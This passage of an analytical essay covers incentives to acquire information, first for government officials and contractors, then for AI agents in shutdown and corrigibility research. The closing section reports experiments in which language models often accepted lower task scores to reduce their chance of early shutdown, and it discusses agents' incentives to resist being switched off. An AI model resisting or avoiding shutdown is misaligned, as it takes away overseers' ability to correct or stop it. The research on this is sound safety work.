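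| Agent, without the safe choice (Szalay) | Nothing | Search succeeds or fails | Higher |
| Agent, without her own safe choice (Ball and Gao) | Small preference bias | Search succeeds or fails | Higher because of the ban, with no further increase from the bias |

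## Evidence from agencies and experiments

The models change one thing at a time, but a change of government can alter several. When a new president takes office, an official's superiors may want different policies, hold different views of the facts and give her less say. Effort is also hard to observe, so researchers measure its results, such as overspending on contracts, or ask officials what they do.

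### When the president changes party

US presidents can replace the people at the top of the federal government but few of those below. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) reports that political appointees are 49 percentage points more likely to be Democrats under a Democratic president than under a Republican one. But appointees hold only about 0.24% of federal positions. Most civil servants stay when the presidency changes party, so the same official works for presidents she presumably agrees with and presidents she doesn't.

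Spenkuch and colleagues used these changes to study procurement officers, who choose contractors for federal agencies and monitor their work. That work includes removing and cleaning up hazardous substances, which accounts for 6.6% of contracts at the EPA. They linked personnel records to voter registrations and to about 1.08 million contracts for services and works handled by more than 15,000 officers. They call an officer politically aligned if she belongs to the president's party, although members of the same party may want different policies.

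The researchers compared each officer's contracts under presidents of her own party with those under other presidents. On average, the final cost of a contract exceeded the initial price by 18.6%. The overrun was about 1.1 percentage points smaller when the officer shared the president's party, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way. That is roughly $1,100 on a $100,000 contract, or 6% of the average overrun. The gap remained when they compared only officers in the same department and year.

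Party made more difference on contracts where the officer's own work probably matters more. The gap was 1.8 points on contracts of at least $25,000 and a statistically insignificant 0.4 points on smaller ones. Delays showed no clear difference overall, but among contracts planned to last at least 148 days, sharing the president's party cut delays by 1.7% of the planned duration, or about 4% of the average delay.

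The effect was about the same size when Obama succeeded Bush as when Trump succeeded Obama, so it does not seem specific to one party. The two groups of officers' overruns did not diverge in the years before a transition. Overruns were also lower when a larger share of a contract's planned duration fell under a president of the officer's party, which suggests that part of the effect arises while the officer supervises the work.

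Spenkuch and colleagues found no sign that officers whose party differs from the president's receive harder contracts or have worse promotion prospects. An officer's workload and the size, planned duration and predicted overrun of her contracts did not change with the president's party, and neither did the link between her performance and her promotion.

They suggest that morale is the more likely explanation, citing about 5.6 million responses to a survey of federal employees from 2006 to 2020. Under Democratic presidents, respondents who were more likely to be Democrats said their work felt more important and they were more willing to exert effort. But the survey did not ask about party, so the researchers had to estimate each person's chance of being a Democrat from sex, minority status and department. Fewer than half of the employees who received the survey answered it. More recent comparisons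 will be harder because the government has since cancelled one year's survey, according to Best Places to Work, a website that ranks federal agencies as employers.

An officer's party is a rough measure of conflict as the models define it. It may reflect a preference bias, a difference of opinion or both, and it does not measure how strongly she cares or how much authority she has. Overruns also depend on how well she drafts and supervises a contract, so they are only indirect evidence of how much she learns.

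### Policy from the White House

A president who disagrees with an agency may also bypass it. *Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo 2020) models a president who has his own policy staff. He and a zealot in the agency each choose how hard to work on a proposal. Each loses e² in utility from effort e, which produces a workable proposal with probability e. The work includes commissioning studies, collecting statistics and consulting experts, so it resembles the search for information in the running example.

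If the president's own effort succeeds, he imposes the policy he wants. If it fails, he can accept the official's proposal or keep the status quo. The official then decides whether to stay and carry out the policy or quit. After an election, the same steps repeat with whoever is then in office.

Suppose the status quo is 0 and the official wants a policy of 0.5. She values a policy by how much closer it is to 0.5 than the status quo is. A friendly president who also wants 0.5 will accept her proposal. If he has no staff of his own, she chooses e to maximise 0.5e − e², which gives e = 0.25. If he has a staff, her proposal matters only when theirs fails. Writing f for the president's effort, she now maximises

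0.5(1 − f)e − e².

The president faces the same calculation with the roles reversed, and both choose 0.2. The official works less even though they agree completely.

The chance of a new policy still rises from 0.25 to 0.36, which is more than enough to justify the president's effort. Cameron and de Figueiredo conclude that a president always gains from having such a staff. That seems slightly too strong, because by the same calculation he loses slightly if he and the official both want a policy above about 0.73. The loss of the official's effort then outweighs what the president's staff contributes.

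A hostile president, who wants a policy below 0, would reject anything the official prefers to the status quo, so the official does no work. The table below adds a case that is not in the original model, in which the official can adopt her own proposal without the president's approval.

| Who makes the decision | Official's effort under a friendly president | Official's effort under a hostile president |
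|---|---|---|
| Official | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| President without a policy staff | 0.25 | 0 |
| President with a policy staff | 0.2 | 0 |

Disagreement makes no difference to her effort when she has authority. It matters only when the president can block what she proposes.

If a hostile president's staff succeeds, the official must decide whether to quit. Cameron and de Figueiredo assume that quitting spares her the distress of taking part in a policy she dislikes, although the policy goes ahead without her. Suppose the new policy is −0.1, which gives her a loss of 0.1 if she stays, and the next president is equally likely to be friendly or hostile. Working under a friendly president would be worth 0.14 to her after subtracting her effort, and working under another hostile one would be worth nothing. Her expected gain from staying is therefore 0.07, which is less than the loss of 0.1, so she quits.

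An official who wants a policy of 1 or more would expect about 0.13 and wait for the next election. Moderates are therefore more likely to leave than extremists. They may even leave under a president from their own side. For example, an official who wants a policy of 0.2 would quit if the friendly president imposed 0.5, because 0.5 is further from her ideal than the status quo was.

In the model, a slacker replaces anyone who quits. The next friendly president then has to work alone, which lowers his chance of a new policy from 0.36 to 0.25. After several changes of party, the agency may be left with only slackers and extreme zealots. Higher pay could persuade the moderates to stay, but the hostile president would have to pay for it and his successor would get most of the benefit.

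Cameron and de Figueiredo do not model how officials acquire expertise, but they suggest that centralized policymaking could drive out the most skilled officials along with the most motivated if zealots also invest in agency-specific skills, as in Gailmard and Patty's model.

### Leaving and learning less

Cameron and de Figueiredo mention the acting head of the EPA's Office of Water, who left in 2017 after 37 years at the agency, as the White House planned to repeal environmental rules. Such departures do not seem typical. Spenkuch and colleagues found no meaningful rise in overall departures around changes of president. Departures did rise among career senior executives in the last quarter of the Obama administration, which fits the model better, since these officials work closest to the appointees.

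The shares of Democrats and Republicans in the civil service as a whole hardly changed with the president's party either, so most officials who disagree with a president apparently stay. Party registration does not show whether moderates leave sooner than extremists, because it does not distinguish a moderate Democrat from an extreme one.

Researchers can use surveys to ask about influence directly. In *Policy Influence, Agency-Specific Expertise, and Exit in the Federal Service*, Bertelli and Lewis (2013) used a 2007–2008 survey of US federal executives, which they describe as the largest ever. Executives were more likely to say they intended to leave if they thought senior civil servants in their agency had little influence over policy. The study therefore concerns authority, or at least executives' beliefs about it.

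Executives were less likely to plan to leave if they had knowledge that other employers would not value. This effect disappeared, and seemed to reverse, where there were plenty of outside jobs. Bertelli and Lewis suggest that people with a lot of agency-specific knowledge may also have skills that other employers want. If so, an agency that takes influence away from its experts could lose some of its best ones. But executives who plan to leave may not do so, and a discontented executive might both want to leave and underestimate her colleagues' influence.

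Richardson (2019), in *Politicization and Expertise*, more directly addresses whether officials learn less. He surveyed federal executives and found that civil servants whose policy preferences differed from political appointees' were more likely to see their agency as politicized. Those who saw it as politicized were more likely to leave and less likely to do things that build policy expertise. His dissertation, *The Politicization of Federal Agencies and Its Consequences* (2017), defines politicization as concentrating policy influence among political appointees.

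Richardson's results link a difference in preferences to a perceived loss of influence, and that loss to less learning. Gailmard and Patty's model would predict this pattern, because discretion rewards a zealot for acquiring expertise. It is less clear that the loss of influence causes the drop in learning. Dislike of the appointees may make an executive both quicker to call the agency politicized and less willing to study.

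Officials may also react before they lose any influence. *Career Civil Servants Socially Embedded Responses to Democratic Backsliding* (2025) uses a survey, interviews and a focus group to examine how career civil servants responded to the Israeli government's attempt to curtail the Supreme Court's powers and replace legal advisers with political appointees. Those who saw the plan as a threat to democracy were more inclined to leave, and less likely to speak up or exert effort at work. According to the article, they responded this way because they expected politicization and reduced influence, and saw a threat to their role.

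Che and Kartik's advisers are driven by the wish to persuade, which would give the Israeli civil servants little reason to work if they expected their superiors to ignore them. But like the surveys of American executives, the study compares people who differ in their politics as well as in the influence they expect to have, and the two may be hard to separate.

### Whether the results contradict the theory

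The procurement study does not test Che and Kartik's claim that disagreement makes advisers look for more evidence. Officers who probably disagree with the president perform worse in the study, but an officer who supervises a clean-up contract has nobody to persuade. If she checks the contractor's invoices carefully, the government pays less whatever the president believes about pollution.

Something besides an officer's preference bias seems to change when she works under a president she opposes, because in the running example an agent with full authority searches equally hard whatever its bias. Her effort may fall because she has less authority or because she cares less about whether the contract succeeds. Spenkuch and colleagues raise the second possibility, suggesting that officials may benefit less from what the government produces when they work for such an administration. In the models'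 terms, her stake strength θ would then have fallen, so the result would fit the claim that a stake motivates effort.

Her superiors may also treat her differently. In the survey of federal employees, politically aligned employees reported more trust and more frequent and constructive feedback from supervisors. These differences were considerably smaller than the differences in morale. Spenkuch and colleagues could not tell whether the differences in trust and feedback arose because aligned employees sought more advice or because supervisors offered it.

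An officer whose stake in a contract's success has fallen may not be indifferent to the outcome. If she strongly opposes the programme, she may want it to fail, which would make her more like Prendergast's official with a negative v than like a slacker. The effect is also small. Large overruns occur under presidents of either party, and whatever keeps officers working under a president they oppose, whether professional pride or fear of a reprimand, seems to depend little on politics.

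Experimenters can separate some of these influences in a laboratory by setting how much money each person gains from a decision. In *The Lure of Authority* (2013), Fehr, Herz and Wilkening had people play a game in which one player could keep the right to decide or delegate it to another. Players with authority put in more effort than their earnings justified, and many of those without it put in less than would have been profitable.

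Authority therefore seems to affect effort more than the material incentives in the models would predict. If officials respond similarly, an officer who loses influence might work less even if she still believes in the programme. However, the players were working for money and had no political commitment to the result, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when someone stops caring about a policy.

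Che and Kartik's regression linking dissent to the length of Supreme Court opinions only weakly supports the persuasion motive, and they have not published its details. They do at least compare cases with different levels of disagreement, but opinion length measures how much the justices wrote, which may have little to do with how much they investigated.

### Separating disagreement from lost influence

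Officials who disagree with their superiors often lose influence as a result. In Gailmard and Patty's model, a legislature gives less discretion to officials who want different policies, and a president gains the most from having his own policy staff when the agency is hostile. A study that finds less effort among officials who disagree with their superiors may therefore be measuring the effect of lost authority.

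One useful case would be officials who lost influence without any new disagreement, such as when a president whom an agency's staff supports moves decisions from the agency to the White House. In the example from Cameron and de Figueiredo's model, the official's effort would then fall from 0.25 to 0.2. The opposite case would be an agency whose staff keeps the authority to decide under a president it opposes. If effort stayed at 0.25, as in the first row of the table, disagreement alone would not reduce effort. If effort fell, the officials might care less about the work, or their superiors might be giving them less support.

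Neither comparison would show what happens to officials who have no stake at all. Voter registration shows which party an official has joined, but not how much the official cares about its policies. Independents don't provide a good test either, since they may still care a great deal about an issue such as clean water. They also don't affect the procurement study's estimate of the effect of alignment, because they never share a party with the president and so their alignment never changes.

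## Rewarding learning without a stake in policy

The fifth premise was that nothing else replaces the stake as a reason to learn. Che and Kartik, and Gailmard and Patty, build this into their models by assuming that the principal cannot pay for what the agent finds out. A bonus would lead Gailmard and Patty's slacker to study, which suggests that the argument depends heavily on this assumption.

### Scoring a forecast

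Suppose Congress wants to know whether an industry's discharges are harmful or trivial, and thinks the two equally likely. It asks an official for the probability q that they are harmful, and the truth comes out a year later. Congress then deducts (1 − q)² from her pay if the discharges were harmful and q² if they were trivial. If she believes the probability is p, she expects to lose

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

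which is smallest when q = p. She therefore does best to report what she believes. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, call a scheme with this property a proper scoring rule. The version here, with squared errors, is the quadratic rule.

If the official honestly reports her probability p, she loses p(1 − p) on average. If she has learned nothing, p is 0.5 and she loses 0.25. An investigation that gives the right answer 80% of the time moves p to 0.8 or 0.2, and she loses 0.16 either way. Investigating therefore saves her 0.09. That is far too little to justify work she would give up 3 to avoid, but Congress can multiply the deduction by S. She then saves 0.09S, which exceeds 3 once S is above about 33.

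This calculation doesn't depend on what Congress does about the discharges, so an official with θ = 0 has the same reason to investigate as anyone else, provided she wants the money. *Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules* points out that strictly proper rules in general, including the quadratic rule, reward greater expertise as well as honesty.

### What an opinion costs

Congress could offer a simple bet instead, paying the official 10 if her answer is right and nothing if it is wrong. She earns 5 on average by guessing and 8 by investigating, so the extra 3 just covers the cost of investigating. But she ends up 5 better off than with no contract, at Congress's expense. A fine would remove this surplus. If she receives 5 when she is right and pays 5 when she is wrong, she earns nothing on average by guessing and 3 by investigating, which is exactly what the investigation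 costs her.

If Congress cannot fine her, much depends on what she could earn elsewhere. Suppose she could earn 5. The original bet then gives her no surplus, because its average payment of 8 only makes up for the other job and the work. The quadratic rule is much more expensive. With S at 33, she would need a basic payment of 33 to be sure of never owing money, and would receive about 28 on average. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) finds that standard rules such as this one can be very far from the best.

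Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) prove much more general results in *Buying Opinions*. Their agent can investigate in any way it likes, though more revealing methods take more effort, and the principal can check neither the method nor the findings. A contract lists the possible reports and sets a payment for each, which depends on what turns out to be true. For any investigation that stops short of certainty, some contract makes the agent choose it and report the result honestly. In standard models of hidden effort, by contrast, a principal cannot obtain every level of effort. If the agent cares only about its average pay and the contract can include fines, the principal pays no more than if it could watch the agent work.

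The contract must also stop the agent from investigating briefly and then leaving. In one of Whitmeyer and Zhang's examples, the principal starts with a 60% estimate and wants an investigation that moves it to 75% or 25%. The agent's cost is twice the average squared change in its estimate, and it can earn 0.65 elsewhere, even after it has investigated. The table applies the example to the industry's discharges. The first contract is Whitmeyer and Zhang's, and the second follows from their method.

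| Agent's report | First contract, if harmful | First contract, if trivial | Second contract, if harmful | Second contract, if trivial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% chance of harm | 1 | 0.0125 | 0.845 | 0.245 |
| 25% chance of harm | 0 | 1.0125 | −0.155 | 1.245 |

An agent that carries out the full investigation receives 0.755 on average under either contract and keeps 0.65 after the 0.105 cost of the work, the same as in the other job. Under the first contract, however, it can do better by running a smaller investigation that reaches about 77% a third of the time and 52% otherwise. It reports only the 77% result and leaves when the result is 52%, which earns it about 0.662.

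The first contract pays too little for the finding that the discharges are probably trivial. That finding is further from the starting estimate, so it takes more work to reach. The second contract pays more for it on average and less for the other finding, which removes the agent's temptation to leave. But it also fines the agent 0.155 for reporting a low chance of harm when the discharges were harmful. A principal who could not impose the fine would have to pay more than 0.755.

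Risk also raises the cost of motivating the official. Suppose the figures in the simple bet measure her satisfaction, which is the square root of her pay. The bet must then pay her 100 when she is right and nothing when she is wrong, an average of 80. A fixed salary of 64 would satisfy her equally but give her no reason to investigate.

A reward can therefore replace a stake completely if the principal knows beforehand what to ask, will see the answer whatever it decides, and hires an agent that doesn't mind risk and can pay a fine (or would earn enough elsewhere). Under those conditions the fifth premise is false. Gailmard and Patty's slacker would investigate as thoroughly as the legislature would pay for, and would have no agenda of her own.

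### When a stake makes learning dearer

Whitmeyer and Zhang treat an agent's own interest in what it learns as a reduction in its cost of learning, so on their view a stake saves the principal money. But some stakes cost the principal more. Suppose Congress pays the official only if her report is correct, and regulates the industry if she reports harm but leaves it alone otherwise.

| What the official cares about besides pay | Smallest reward that makes her investigate |
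|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| A correct decision, worth 3 to her | 7 |
| Regulation, worth 3 to her whatever the facts | 15 |

The second official gains from the investigation directly, because it raises the chance of a correct decision from 50% to 80%. The third, who wants regulation, can guarantee it by reporting harm without investigating. An honest investigation would halve her chance of getting it, so Congress must compensate her for that as well as for the work.

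Making both officials indifferent would raise the price of the second official's investigation from 7 to 10 and lower the price of the third's from 15 to 10. If the principal can pay for learning, removing a stake does harm only when the stake depended on getting the decision right.

According to *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), scoring rules guarantee honesty only if money is worth as much to the agent in one state as in the other, and the quadratic rule also requires the agent to be indifferent to risk. An official whose house would lose its value if the discharges were harmful would need money more in that case, so she would overstate the probability of harm.

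### Paying for precision

An official can usually investigate a little more or a little less. In *Optimal Forecasting Incentives*, Osband (1989) studied a forecaster who can buy precision at a constant cost per unit. The principal cannot verify the cost or the precision, and does not know how good the forecaster is. Osband found that offering several contracts, so that forecasters sort themselves by skill, tends to be worth much less than making them compete.

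Neyman and colleagues ask which scoring rule buys the most precision. Their expert predicts whether a biased coin will land heads tomorrow and can flip it today as often as she likes, at a fixed cost per flip. Plants can take the place of flips. Suppose Congress scores the official's forecast of whether a plant picked at random exceeds some level of discharge. She begins by thinking that any share of plants from 0 to 1 is equally likely to exceed it. After sampling n plants, she expects to lose

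S[1/6 + 1/(6(n + 2))]

under the quadratic rule. The first term is the uncertainty about a single plant that remains even if she knows the share exactly. If each sample costs her 1 and she must choose n in advance, she samples 12 plants when S is 1,200 and 26 when S is 4,800.

Doubling the number of samples takes roughly four times the reward. Halving an expert's typical error takes about 16 times the reward, because the error falls only with the square root of the number of samples, so she needs four times as many. Neyman and colleagues prove that this relation also holds for an expert who decides after each flip whether to continue, provided that flips are cheap. Rewarding an expert through scores alone can therefore become very expensive when high precision is needed.

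The choice of proper scoring rule has some effect on forecast error. Neyman and colleagues derive an index that ranks these rules by the error that remains when their average payment is the same. By that index, the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, leaves about 7% less error than the quadratic rule.

These calculations require the principal to know what learning costs the agent. Carroll's *Robust incentives for information acquisition* (2019) drops that assumption. Its principal knows some of the ways an expert could investigate, suspects there are others, and wants the contract with the best guaranteed result. Carroll's *Robust Incentives for Effort* (2013) contains a simple case. Suppose an agent could do work that costs it 10 and earns the principal 90 on average, and the principal pays it a third of the earnings.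 The agent can make 20 this way after its costs, so it will do something else only if that leaves it with at least as much. The principal therefore pays the agent at least 20 on average whatever the agent does, and since it keeps twice what it pays out, it is sure of at least 40 on average.

The best contract for information is a variation on this. The expert picks a decision from a restricted list, and the principal pays the expert a fraction of what that decision would have earned, given what turns out to be true. The principal can still take a better decision that is not on the list. *Incentivizing Information Acquisition with Worst-Case Guarantees* (2020) likewise finds that paying several experts fixed shares of a company's profits limits how far the company can fall short of the ideal result.

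A share of the earnings is itself a stake in the outcome, but one the principal has designed. In the running example, it gives an indifferent agent a positive θ with b equal to zero.

### Answers that never arrive

Whitmeyer and Zhang call the situation hopeless if the agent is the principal's only source of information about the truth. Sometimes, though, the principal can form its own opinion later and pay the agent according to its decision. Baseball scouts earn a bonus when a player they recommended makes the team, and headhunters earn a fee when the client hires their candidate. Whitmeyer and Zhang note that such contracts cannot motivate every kind of investigation, may leave the agent with a larger surplus, and may distort the principal's own decision. They can also tempt the agent to recommend whatever the principal already favours.

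In *Monitoring experts*, Azrieli (2021) proposes checking experts against each other. The experts have no stake in the decision, and the principal never learns the truth. The cheapest contract pays them only if they all give the same answer. Suppose Congress hires two officials, who can each investigate at a cost of 3 and be right 80% of the time. If both investigate, they agree with probability 0.68. If one guesses instead, they agree half the time. A payment of about 16.7 for agreement is therefore enough to make investigating worthwhile. Each official then receives about 11.3 on average, compared with 8 when Congress can check their answers against the truth.

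The US National Science Foundation used a similar idea in a 2013 trial. Grant applicants reviewed each other's proposals and improved their own standing by ranking them as the other reviewers did. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, employers can make payment depend on whether a worker's answer matches those of other workers.

The obvious weakness is that two officials can both answer "harmful" without looking, always agree, and collect 16.7 each. Azrieli replies that experts who cannot talk to each other may find it hard to settle on the same answer, so their best way to agree is to report the truth. This defense seems less likely to hold inside an agency, where colleagues talk and one answer may be the obvious default.

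Even when results become visible, the principal may see them only for the action it took. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, show that scoring forecasts can then produce bad advice. Suppose an official recommends whether to require new equipment and predicts the result, and Congress follows her recommendation. The equipment has an even chance of cleaning up the river, while doing nothing is certain to leave it dirty. Under the paper's version of the quadratic rule, a certain prediction that comes true earns 1 and an honest prediction of even chances earns 0.5, so the official recommends doing nothing.

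They prove that the only way around this is to give or sell the expert shares in the principal's project, which pay more the better it turns out for the principal. The shares reward her for recommending the best action and for honestly reporting how well she expects it to turn out on average. They cannot reward her for honesty about anything else, such as the chance of a disaster, without also affecting what she recommends.

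A forecast may also lose its value because the principal acts on the same problem. According to *Optimal Information Acquisition Under Intervention*, if policy makers are sure to hold an outcome at 2%, a forecaster can predict 2% without studying anything. Policy is rarely that effective, but the more it stabilizes an outcome, the less a forecaster gains from learning what would otherwise have moved it.

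### Questions that nobody scores

An indifferent official whose pay depends on her forecast of metals in the wastewater has no reason to test for anything else. If the plants have begun to use a new solvent, an official who cares about the river may look for it, but the indifferent one will look only if someone in Congress asked about it. This problem also applies to any other reward that someone has to specify in advance, including those that developers use to train language models.

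A reward can even draw a committed official away from a more valuable question. Suppose an official cares about the same things as Congress, and that a signal about metals is worth 0.5 to each of them and a signal about the solvent 0.6. Her payoff falls by the square of her total effort on the two. Without a reward, she works only on the solvent, finds a signal with probability 0.3, and gives Congress an expected gain of 0.18. If Congress adds a reward worth 0.15 for a signal about metals, she switches to metals and works harder, finding a signal with probability 0.325. Congress's expected gain falls to about 0.163, even before subtracting the reward.

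The principal must also decide whose results to reward. *The Design of Information Acquisition and Sharing* (Migrow and Squintani, 2023) considers two managers who can each study their own market and tell the other what they find. If the markets are similar enough and research is not too expensive, headquarters should tie each manager's pay to the other's results. A manager who has done no research will pass off a guess as a finding. This harms his colleague, who combines the guess with real research, more than it harms him, because he can rely on the colleague's report. If the markets have little in common, or managers would admit to having done no research, each manager's pay should depend on his own results.

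### Keeping the job as the reward

Governments rarely offer their officials bets, but they do decide whether to keep them in office. In *Constraining to Motivate*, Liu shows that an official's wish to stay in office can weaken her incentive to learn.

In Liu's model, the right policy is 0 (the status quo), 1 (a moderate reform) or r (a radical reform), where r is more than 2. The status quo and the radical reform are each right with probability p, and the moderate reform is right otherwise. The principal's loss is the squared distance between the chosen policy and the right one. Some officials share this loss, while others always want the status quo. The principal sees which policy an official chose but decides whether to keep her before learning whether it was right. The principal never learns whether she investigated.

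An official who shares the principal's aims chooses the moderate reform if she knows nothing. If she learned that the status quo was right, she still wouldn't choose it, because she would look like an official who always wants it and would lose her job. Information helps her only when the radical reform is right, so it is worth

p(r − 1)².

If she did not care about keeping the job, she would also use it when the status quo was right, and it would be worth

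p((r − 1)² + 1).

With p = 0.2 and r = 3, these values are 0.8 and 1. If an investigation costs 0.9, only the official who does not care about her job will investigate. The other official cares just as much about policy, but the incentive meant to control her behavior has reduced her reason to learn.

Information is worth nothing to an indifferent official here, because she can keep her job by choosing the moderate reform without studying anything. Retention would work much better if the principal saw the result before deciding whether to keep her. It would then resemble the simple bet, and an investigation that cost 3 would be worthwhile for an official who valued the job at 10 or more.

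Liu's remedy is to remove the status quo as an option. Officials who dislike change then choose the moderate reform, so the principal can dismiss anyone who chooses it and keep anyone who chooses the radical reform. Suppose the job is worth 2. An official who shares the principal's aims will now give up as much as 1.2 to get information, of which 0.8 comes from better policy and 0.4 from the chance of keeping her job. Unlike Szalay's ban on the safe choice, this remedy works partly through the official's career. It is also less certain to work, because officials may still all choose the moderate reform without investigating and keep their jobs. In that case, the principal is no worse off than before.

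The remedy depends on the official's own stake in policy. She could keep her job by choosing the radical reform without investigating, but the harm it would do if it were wrong deters her. An indifferent official would not mind that harm, so she would choose the radical reform every time and learn nothing.

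## AI agents designed to be indifferent or deferential

Safety researchers have proposed AI agents that are indifferent to certain events or that defer to a person. Most of these proposals aim to ensure that people can still correct an agent or switch it off. Whether such an agent would still have a reason to learn depends on which stake the design removes.

### Which facts are worth learning

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) give a general test for whether an agent would benefit from knowing a fact. They draw the agent's situation as a diagram whose nodes stand for facts, the agent's decision and its payoffs, with arrows running from causes to effects. An arrow from a fact to the decision means that the agent knows the fact when it decides. To test a fact the agent doesn't know, they add that arrow and check whether the highest expected payoff the agent can achieve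 goes up.

The diagram alone is often enough to show that a fact has no value to the agent. Everitt and colleagues prove that a fact can be valuable only if it adds to what the agent can learn from its other observations about a payoff its decision can affect. A fact that meets this condition is valuable for some choices of the numbers in the diagram, but not for all.

One of their examples is a system that predicts applicants' university grades from the high school they attended. In the imagined group of students, gender has no effect on grades, so data on gender wouldn't improve the predictions. Race affects grades only through the high school a student attends, so data on race would improve the predictions only if the system had no data on the school.

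The test's results match the calculations for human officials. Facts about the plants have no value to an indifferent official on a fixed salary, or to one who only carries out an instruction as given, because they don't bear on any payoff her decision can affect. The facts become valuable to either official if Congress scores her forecast of the discharges.

The test leaves out the resources needed to learn a fact. A fact that passes may still take more resources to find than it is worth, and an agent that doesn't make the best decision available may fail to look for it even when finding it would take few.

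### Indifference to shutdown

An agent with a task to finish usually does worse at it if someone switches it off, so it may have a reason to resist. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes utility indifference, a remedy that Armstrong proposed in 2015. The designer adds a varying correction to the agent's utility so that the agent always expects as much utility from shutting down as from carrying on.

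The correcting term removes the agent's stake in the shutdown but not in the task. Suppose an AI agent with θ = 1 must set the wastewater limit from the running example. There is a 20% chance that Congress will switch it off after it has searched but before it has set the limit, in which case the limit stays at 0. Without the correcting term, a signal helps the agent only if it keeps running, so the signal is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and the agent searches until p = 0.2. With the term, a shutdown gives the agent whatever it expected to achieve by continuing, including the benefit of any signal it has found. The signal is then worth the full 0.5 and p rises to 0.25, so indifference to shutdown makes this agent search harder.

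The agent does lose its reason to learn about the shutdown itself, because what it expects to get no longer depends on how likely Congress is to press the button or whether the button works. It would therefore not sacrifice anything to test the button. Such an agent falls short of what Soares and colleagues asked for in "Corrigibility" (2015), which Thorstad (2026) summarises in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. They wanted agents that tolerate or assist attempts to alter them or turn them off, do not deceive their programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct them.

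According to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the best Soares and colleagues could achieve was an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Such an agent has no more reason to learn from a shutdown than from a power cut, even though a shutdown may be good evidence that Congress disliked what the agent was about to do.

### Neutrality about running time

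*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents that have preferences only between courses of action of the same length. Such an agent prefers a good report to a bad one if both take a week, but has no preference between working for a week and working for a month. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent is neutral about how long it runs. It therefore turns down any option that gives worse results for some running times and better results for no running time, even if the option makes a longer run more likely.

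The proposal is a failsafe in case developers have given an agent the wrong goals. It does not change the agent's stake strength θ or preference bias b in the task. If θ is positive, the agent still has a reason to learn anything that would improve its work no matter how long it runs. If b is large, it will use what it learns to pursue the wrong outcome, at least until someone switches it off.

To train such an agent, developers have it repeat a task many times and choose how long to run each time. Its reward is its score as a share of the best possible score for that running time, and the reward shrinks if it has often chosen that running time before. The agent therefore does best by varying its running time and scoring as high as it can each time. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first tried this on simple agents that move around a grid collecting coins, in *Towards shutdownable agents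 via stochastic choice*.

They also defined two measures, usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness is the agent's expected score as a share of the best possible score for the running time it chooses. Neutrality is how evenly the agent chooses between running times. With two running times, neutrality is 0 if the agent always picks the same one and 1 if it picks each half the time.

Cullen and colleagues extended the method to neural networks on the grid and to language models. An earlier version of their results included a neutrality of 1.00 for two language models. In October 2026 they reported that some of those results partly reflected the order in which the options appeared. They repeated the experiments with larger models and the options in random order, and the table below gives the new results. PPO and A2C are standard algorithms for training agents by reward, and "ordinary" training rewards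 only the task score.

| System | Usefulness, ordinary training | Usefulness, neutrality training | Neutrality, ordinary training | Neutrality, neutrality training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid agent (PPO) | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0 | 0.747 |
| Grid agent (A2C) | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0 | 0.769 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.031 | 0.798 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.020 | 0.759 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.058 | 0.648 |
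| gpt-oss-20b | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.036 | 0.880 |

The language models were much less neutral when they could change their chances of shutdown by accepting lower scores. In one test question, a model is summarising a legal case. It has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, which would give the summary a score of 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, which would give it a 9. The model can spend time on a script that raises the chance of a late shutdown to 75% but lowers the two scores to 1 and 7. This raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent would decline because the summary would be worse whether the shutdown came early or late. After neutrality training, the four models accepted such offers in 66% to 93% of their answers, compared with 86% to 98% after ordinary training.

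The usefulness scores suggest that this training left the models' stake in the task intact, since the models still nearly always chose the better piece of work. But the questions included the score each option would get, so the models had nothing to find out. The experiments therefore don't show whether a neutral agent would investigate.

Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up the benefits of running longer. In one of his examples, an agent on a grid has two steps, or five if it presses a button. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects more coins, while a neutral agent presses it only half the time. Both can get the maximum usefulness score, because it compares each run with the best run of the same length. Adding coins that only a longer run can reach can make the neutral agent's loss arbitrarily large. Cullen and colleagues accept that the expected score would better match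 the everyday meaning of usefulness. They cite Thornley's argument that neutral agents can be useful in this sense too, and plan to test it.

This objection matters for learning because investigations take time. Suppose an agent drafting a wastewater rule is equally likely to have a week or a month. In a week it can only guess, for a payoff of −1, but in a month it can get laboratory results, for a payoff of −0.5. Requesting more time would raise the chance of a month to 90%, but would take effort away from the draft and lower the payoff by 0.05 however long the agent gets. The request would raise the expected payoff from −0.75 to −0.6, so an ordinary agent would make it. A neutral agent would not, although it would use the laboratory results if it got the month anyway. A principal who wants those results would have to give the agent the month without being asked.

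Neutrality also does not determine whether the agent would begin an investigation that made its draft worse after one week but better after one month. The rule applies only to options that are worse for some running time and better for none.

### Deferring to an overseer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the agent a reason to accept shutdown. Their agent wants whatever its overseer wants but is unsure what that is, so its deference serves her informed wishes. The agent is considering an action whose value to the overseer, U, only she knows. It can act without asking her, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and let her approve it or switch the agent off.

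Suppose the action's value, U, is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Acting at once gives an average of 0, as does switching off. If the agent defers to an overseer who never makes mistakes, she approves the action when U is +1 and stops it otherwise, for an average of 0.5. The agent would get the same average if it learned U first and acted only when U was +1, so it gains nothing by learning U.

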